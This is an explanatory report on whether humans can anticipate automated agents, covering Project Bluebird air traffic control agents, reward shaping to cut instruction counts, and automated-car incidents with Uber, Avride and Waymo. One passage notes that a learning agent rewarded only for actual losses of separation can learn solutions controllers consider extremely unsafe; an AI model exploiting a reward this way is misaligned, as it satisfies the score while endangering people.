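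Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the final exercises stay hidden. An agent completes three half-hour final exercises. For each one, an instructor watches and writes a report that grades each skill on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the three reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory overall. Like real trainees, the agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

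The first two agents to take the test were not reinforcement-learning agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon plans a route for each aircraft and improves the plans with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations and builds on the better ones. The assessor gave these results:

| Agent and date | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
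|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Controlling means giving effective instructions, and coordination means handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level. Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed levels. In the individual exercises, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to Hawk's rules, which produce techniques that instructors recognise, while Falcon tends to look for highly optimised paths.

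Both agents failed on safety even though neither let two aircraft get too close. The assessor noted several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety, and criticised Hawk for one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller cannot give any further instructions.

Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross. A program may let it climb without stopping, predicting that it will be well above the other aircraft by the time they meet. That prediction will be wrong if the pilot starts the climb late. A controller who follows the taught method stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and lets it continue once they have passed. If the pilot climbed on time, a score that counted only actual losses of separation would rate the two methods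 equally.

Hawk improved between the two rounds after its developers revised it using the assessor's comments. For example, they made it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Such detailed comments are a clear advantage over a single score. But three exercises are a small sample, so Hawk's new grades are only preliminary evidence that it would do as well in unfamiliar traffic.

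The grades also depend on who gives them. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This is far better than chance, but two instructors could still grade the same exercise differently. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, which suggests that they did not find the agents' behaviour unusually hard to judge.

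### Teaching a learning agent to give fewer instructions

Project Bluebird has also trained reinforcement-learning agents, but on much simpler tasks than the trainee exercises. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of such agents to give far too many instructions, which makes them hard to work with.

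The agent guided two aircraft along their routes for half an hour. Every six seconds it could turn one of them 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. When its reward depended only on navigation, it gave an average of 113 instructions per run and kept switching between left and right. No pilot could reasonably follow these instructions, and they would leave little room on the radio channel for other messages.

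The researchers therefore added a penalty for instructions given close together. If n is the number of six-second steps since the last instruction, the extra reward at each step is:

r = n/10 − 1 if n is less than 10, and 0 otherwise

With n = 0 at the instruction itself, the penalty for one instruction is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 points. The penalty for three instructions a minute apart is 16.5 points, but for three in a row it is 1 + 1 + 5.5 = 7.5, because each new instruction cuts off the penalty for the one before. The agent therefore learned to give no instructions most of the time and then give several in a row. The average fell from 113 to 14.5.

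A second step, which the researchers call action-stacking, merges each burst into one instruction. Before an instruction goes out, the program updates the aircraft's assigned heading and runs the policy again, while the simulated aircraft stay where they are. It repeats this until the policy selects no action or a turn for the other aircraft. Seven turns of 10 degrees then become "turn right 70 degrees". Action-stacking halved the average again, to 7.2. It probably also makes the agent easier to anticipate, since a pilot or controller who hears one turn of 70 degrees knows the final heading at once.

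These low numbers come from runs in which the agent had no reward for keeping the two aircraft apart. When the researchers added one, the agent gave an average of 81 instructions per run even with stacking, or about one every 22 seconds for two aircraft. It also let the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other in one of 100 runs. A comparison agent that could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly did worse, giving 126 instructions and letting the aircraft come that close in nine runs. Neither agent took the trainee assessment, and both performed far below the standard a trainee would need to pass.

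The safety reward was at least closer to what instructors look for. It penalised the agent when aircraft were forecast to come too close together, rather than when they actually did. Carvell and colleagues criticise an earlier learning agent that was penalised only for actual losses of separation, because an agent trained this way can learn solutions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe.

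### Whether colleagues could follow the plan

A human curriculum tests whether an agent works in a way that other controllers know, which a score for safety or fuel doesn't measure. Controllers share techniques because they learned them on similar courses. These techniques work somewhat like the conventions of Hanabi players, and an agent that learned alone might never discover them. If an agent uses them, a controller working with it is more likely to see what it is trying to do. If it also ensures separation, she has time to work out the rest, because the aircraft will stay apart for a while even if she does nothing. This would matter most if the agent failed and she had to take over.

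The assessment gives only indirect evidence of this. Instructors judged the agents' work as observers and did not have to predict the next instruction or take over halfway through. The assessment also left out communication and human factors, which include much of what a controller needs from a colleague. Instructors who grade against taught techniques can also mark down a good solution because it is unfamiliar. Falcon's plans may have scored lower on controlling partly for this reason, although its safety problems were real.

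A third Bluebird agent, Mallard, shows how designers might build an agent to work with controllers from the start. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that optimised solutions often look erratic to controllers, and that preferences such as tidy headings are very hard to express in a formula. Mallard instead chooses from a ranked list of standard manoeuvres. Before using one, it simulates the sector's traffic with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, and moves on to the next manoeuvre if any aircraft come too close to each other.

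Kent and colleagues plan two displays. One, for training and reviewing exercises, shows which conflict Mallard found and why it chose each manoeuvre. The other, for live traffic, shows mainly where each aircraft will go and when the next instructions are due. MAHALO instead added reasons to each piece of advice while the controller was deciding. A controller who can see the planned paths can anticipate what the agent will do without understanding how it chose them, and can check whether the aircraft will stay apart.

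Controllers who walked through some examples said that Mallard's reasoning broadly resembled their own, but the developers have not yet tested the displays with controllers or put the agent through the full assessment. Researchers could test more directly how well instructors anticipate the agent's actions by pausing the recorded exercises, asking instructors what the agent will do next and whether it will be safe, and comparing the answers with their predictions for a human trainee.

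## Automated cars, their supervisors and other road users

The supervisor of an automated car may have two or three seconds to intervene, whereas an air traffic controller who doubts an agent's plan often has minutes to change it. At 40 mph a car covers about 54 metres in three seconds, and in that time the supervisor has to notice a problem, decide that the car will not deal with it, and brake or steer. Pedestrians and other drivers cannot take over the car at all, so they depend even more on being able to predict what it will do.

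### How much of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning

Developers have published research on training driving software with reinforcement learning, but disclose much less about the methods used in the cars they put on public roads. The accident reports and recall notices for the cases below do not say whether reinforcement learning produced the behaviour at fault. Investigators documented the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in the most detail, and the decisive behaviour in that case came largely from rules that engineers had chosen.

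The cases are therefore evidence about automated driving in general. They are still relevant to reinforcement-learning agents, because a supervisor has to anticipate what the car will do however its designers produced the policy. Some of the faults also resemble the effects of a badly weighted reward, where the software gave one goal too much priority over another, but engineers can make the same mistake in hand-written rules.

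### Why it is hard to watch a car that rarely fails

The doctors in the sepsis experiments were shown a recommendation and had a reason to judge it, but a car's supervisor gets no such prompt. If a test car averages 25 mph and needs its supervisor to intervene once every 10,000 miles, the supervisor will watch for 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between interventions. Halving the failure rate would increase that to twenty weeks.

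The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on this problem in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. Rare failures also make it hard to learn where a system goes wrong. The workers in the assembly-line game needed repeated mistakes to learn one simple error boundary, while this supervisor would see about five failures a year, possibly all of different kinds.

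Even an attentive supervisor has to judge whether the car is about to act. Suppose it is approaching a stationary lorry at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second). The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The car needs 80 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and 23 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 27 metres before it starts to brake, so to prevent a crash she has to decide by the time the lorry is 50 metres away. The car reaches that point 30 metres, or 1.7 seconds, after it should have started to brake.

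A supervisor who knows that the car always starts braking at 80 metres can take over as soon as it fails to. One who knows only that it sometimes brakes late must either take over many times unnecessarily or risk waiting too long. An alarm helps only if it sounds before the 50-metre point.

Drivers of ordinary cars with partial automation have the same job, because these systems steer and control speed but need the driver's constant attention. NTSB (2026) investigated fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which the vehicles recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. The safety issues investigators listed included weaknesses in driver monitoring, the technology that checks whether a driver is paying attention. They also listed drunk driving, so the two crashes don't clearly show how automation affects a sober driver's attention.

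### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat. NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
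| 5.6 | Detects her, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
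| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's lane, too late to steer around, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The system detected the woman early enough but could not predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings.

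Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It could not, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. By then it was less than 4 metres from the woman and travelling at about 40 mph.

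The investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. They calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

They also blamed Uber's supervision of its operators. Five months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers rarely looked at the recordings from inside the cars. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet about 50,000 times. That much uneventful driving could easily persuade someone that the car didn't need watching.

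The design would have made the job harder for an attentive operator too. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement, but if she had seen the woman, she probably could not have told from it whether the car had also detected the danger. An operator who expects a car to brake may well give it a moment to do so, and this car was delaying its response during that same moment to give the operator time to act.

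Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. In Volvo's simulations, this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. After the crash, Uber left the Volvo system on, gradually removed the delay and made its software keep a record of where an object had been. These changes are more dependable than telling operators to concentrate because they don't rely on the operator's attention.

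### Avride's supervised taxis

The Tempe case was a single crash with an exceptionally distracted operator, but a more recent federal investigation covers a whole fleet. On 6 May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury, among an estimated 200 cars. In every crash, the automated system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat.

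Videos of the crashes show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A supervisor can see a stationary object in advance but will find it hard to tell whether the car will brake for it, and may have no warning of a sudden move sideways until it starts.

Avride recalled its software in August 2026 because cars using it could move sideways with too little notice. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), this could happen "regardless of the activation of the indicator signal" and left the operator without enough time to intervene. If two cars are travelling side by side 1.7 metres apart, a gentle lane change at 0.7 metres per second closes the gap in 2.4 seconds. An abrupt swerve at 1.5 metres per second closes it in 1.1 seconds, before an operator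 who needs 1.5 seconds to react can touch the wheel.

Avride also reports that the software could make these faulty manoeuvres "with high confidence". An alarm that sounds only when the software's confidence is low would therefore have missed them. The main fix was to stop the car from changing lanes when it detected a possible conflict. Avride says these changes had reached all its cars by 27 April, before the investigation began. A later update adds a collision warning for the operator, but the company has not published evidence that operators react to it in time.

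The 16 crashes are not enough to judge how effective the operators were, because crash reports leave out the crashes that operators prevented. If operators had prevented 1,000 others, they would have stopped nearly all potential crashes, but if they had prevented only four, they would have stopped a fifth. Avride reviewed its records of takeovers and near misses, but the recall report gives no totals. The report also refers to 21 incidents, while NHTSA's opening summary lists 16 crashes, and it does not explain the difference.

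### Driverless taxis and school buses

Cars without a safety driver accounted for 5% of reported crashes of light automated vehicles in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025, according to NHTSA figures in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026). Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its problems with school buses show how a car can surprise people who had good reason to think they understood it.

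American drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this caused no trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while children could still be crossing.

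Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over incidents in which its cars drove around stopped school buses. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The company had installed a correction by 17 November, but the incidents continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 incidents by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused. When CBS asked about the federal investigation, Waymo replied that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers.

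In one later incident, a person made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it.

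With remote assistance, a human supervisor hundreds of miles away steps in only when the software requests help, so she doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for ten weeks. But she has not been following the situation when the request arrives, and here the software acted on her bad advice, as a doctor might. A stricter rule could keep the car stationary whenever its sensors detect a possible school bus, regardless of the supervisor's answer. This would cause some unnecessary delays, but probably few people would object to them when children might be crossing.

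In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry to determine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Closed lanes, floodwater and emergency crews

Waymo's cars have made similar mistakes on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in Phoenix in April when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. It recalled 3,871 cars, changed the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

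A Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone in May. Slade told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police ahead, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The passengers could not steer the car out. Passengers can press a button that makes the car pull over, but the software still has to choose where to stop, even in a closed lane full of workers and machinery.

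On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed part of a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that a Waymo car tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other state where it offered them.

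*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video of the second incident, in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. When police weave a patrol car across the lanes to hold back traffic, they rely on drivers to understand what it means. An officer who can't count on that has to use his patrol car as a barrier, which puts him at greater risk.

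Ambulance crews have a similar problem. A video taken around the time of a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026 shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near the scene, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. A human driver in the way can respond to shouting or waving. The video does not show how long the car delayed the ambulance or whether the delay harmed anyone.

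On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The company recalled 3,791 cars and kept them away from places likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A passenger who felt the car slow down would reasonably have expected it to stop. Explaining what the car had detected would not have corrected this expectation, because the car had detected the hazard correctly and erred only in its response.

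### Sudden stops and rear-end crashes

Automated cars also stop when road users behind them don't expect it. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, which found dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in one year. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the cars had often braked for debris that wasn't there. Engadget also mentions a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road.

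If sudden stops surprise other drivers, those drivers should hit automated cars from behind, and at first sight they do. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, classified 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Rear-end crashes made up 31% of those involving light vehicles, and in 97% of these rear-end crashes another vehicle hit the automated car. Uber's test cars had a similar record before the Tempe crash, with another vehicle hitting the Uber car in 33 of 37 incidents, 25 times from behind.

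The 97% is striking because every ordinary rear-end crash between two cars has one that hits and one that gets hit, so the average car is in each position about equally often. But two very different records would produce it. Suppose that over a certain distance, human drivers hit the car in front 10 times and get hit from behind 10 times:

| Driver | Hits the car in front | Gets hit from behind | Share of rear-end crashes in which it gets hit |
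|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Careful automated car | 0.3 | 10 | 97% |
| Surprising automated car | 0.6 | 20 | 97% |

The careful car almost never hits anyone and gets hit as often as a human-driven car, while the car that surprises other road users gets hit twice as often. Researchers need the number of miles driven to tell the two apart, and Wiacek's figures do not include it.

Of the automated cars that were hit from behind while driving themselves, 78% of those without a safety driver had already stopped, as had 68% of those with one. Only about 12% of the two groups combined were slowing down. This suggests that hard braking in moving traffic causes a minority of these crashes. However, a car would count as stopped whether it had stopped abruptly one second before the impact or had been waiting at a red light for a minute.

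### Reading a car's intentions

Other road users judge what a car will do mainly from how it moves. Pedestrians take a car that slows and stops as a sign that they can cross, which makes the school-bus fault worse. Reuters reports that in one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. A child might have stayed on the kerb if the car had never slowed down.

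Lights and displays on the outside of a car could make its plans clearer, but the cases show several ways they can fail. Avride's indicators did not always give enough notice, even to an operator watching the car. Hazard lights can also convey too little. Espeland describes a car stopped at the kerb with its hazard lights on to collect a passenger. When the passenger opened the rear door, a passing car hit it. The lights showed the other driver that the car had stopped, but not that a door was about to open into her lane. This situation is common, since 24% of the driverless cars sideswiped by vehicles travelling in the same direction were picking up passengers.

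A display of a car's plan also becomes wrong if the plan changes. Suppose a car shows a sign that it is giving way, and a pedestrian needs five seconds to cross two lanes. The software makes a new plan every fraction of a second, and after two seconds it calculates that the car should move. A sign that was accurate when she stepped off the kerb is then wrong while she is still crossing. MuZero's plans could change in the same way in the Sokoban experiment. A car that shows such a sign should therefore commit to waiting until the pedestrian has crossed, unless moving is the only way to avoid a crash.

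None of these incidents shows how often people misread an automated car. Researchers could measure this with the method from the spacecraft-landing game. They could show people recordings of automated and human-driven cars approaching a crossing, stop each recording a few seconds before the car gives way or drives on, and ask which it will do. If people predicted human drivers much better, that would be direct evidence that the automated cars are harder to read. Adding a display to some of the recordings would show whether it helped people predict what the car would do, including when the car later changed its plan.

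Some drivers have decided not to rely on their predictions of how automated cars will behave. A Los Angeles driver quoted in FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* keeps his distance because "you never know how software is going to react." If most drivers did the same, the cars would get hit less often, and part of their good safety record would come from other people's caution.

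### Safer on average

Waymo's safety record looks good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year, according to Engadget. By November 2026, Waymo itself was claiming larger reductions, of 95% in serious crashes and 82% in crashes with injuries, Potter reports.

The meaning of these figures depends on how automated cars are compared with human drivers. Human drivers often don't report minor bumps, while operators of automated cars have to report many of theirs, so a count of all crashes can make the automated cars look worse than they are. Comparing robotaxis with all American drivers would make them look better than they are, because they operate only in selected cities and can be taken off the road during floods. A fair comparison uses human drivers on the same streets,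 at the same times and in the same weather.

Serious crashes are also rare, which makes their rate uncertain. Suppose automated cars had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40. That is 95% fewer, but with only two crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 82% to 99%. Even so, the insurers' figure and Waymo's own both show a large advantage for the cars, which probably have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

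Crash counts without mileage are a poor guide to whether automated cars are becoming safer or more dangerous. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Both can be true, because if the cars drive four times as far and crash three quarters as often per mile, the number of crashes triples.

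An automated car can nevertheless be safer on average and more dangerous to particular people. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance, including one road worker behind cones, and automated cars injure 20 over the same distance, including five such workers. Total injuries fall by 80%, but the workers' risk rises fivefold. The workers did not choose to share the lane with an automated car, and a closed lane is where they have most reason to expect no traffic. No such pattern of injuries has appeared, and Waymo says that the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions. But California's regulator called the cars an imminent hazard without waiting for a collision.

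An average over past miles can also miss a new fault. When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the mistake usually affects only that car, but seven Waymo cars drove between cones on the same day because they ran the same software. A software update introduced the school-bus fault, so the fleet's record up to that summer could not have revealed it. People who had learned that these cars wait for school buses could no longer rely on them to do so.

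### What data would show the harm

For closed lanes and school buses, the most useful figure would be the share of encounters in which the car does the wrong thing. A rate per mile can mislead badly. Education Week (2026) cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. They drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so they commit about 14 violations per million miles. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, when its cars were driving around 2 million miles a week according to NHTSA. That is less than one citation per million miles.

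This comparison makes the cars look more than ten times better than human drivers, but it compares an estimate of all violations by human drivers with only the Waymo violations that led to a citation. It also ignores how often each meets a school bus, and a taxi working mainly in the evening would meet hardly any. The Austin incident in January is one of the few cases where human drivers and an automated car met the same bus at the same moment, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Cameras on school buses could record thousands of such encounters and show how many cars of each kind stopped, passed, or stopped and then moved off.

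Crash reports also leave out much of the harm that surprise can cause. If a driver swerves to avoid a robotaxi stopped in the road and hits a third car, the robotaxi's operator may never have to report it. Blocking an ambulance doesn't count as a crash, so crash reports omit that too. Austin's public dashboard of problems with automated cars includes incidents without a collision. It had logged 31 incidents for 2026 by mid-May, according to the Dallas Observer, while Dallas had no similar dashboard.

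Researchers could use automated cars' sensors to find out whether the cars surprise the drivers around them. The sensors can record how close the vehicle behind comes and how hard it brakes. Researchers would need to compare each stop with stops by human drivers at the same junctions and in similar traffic. If the drivers behind automated cars brake hard more often, the cars are harder to anticipate, even if almost none of those moments end in a crash. Researchers could repeat the comparison after every software update to see whether a car that people had learned to predict had started to behave differently.
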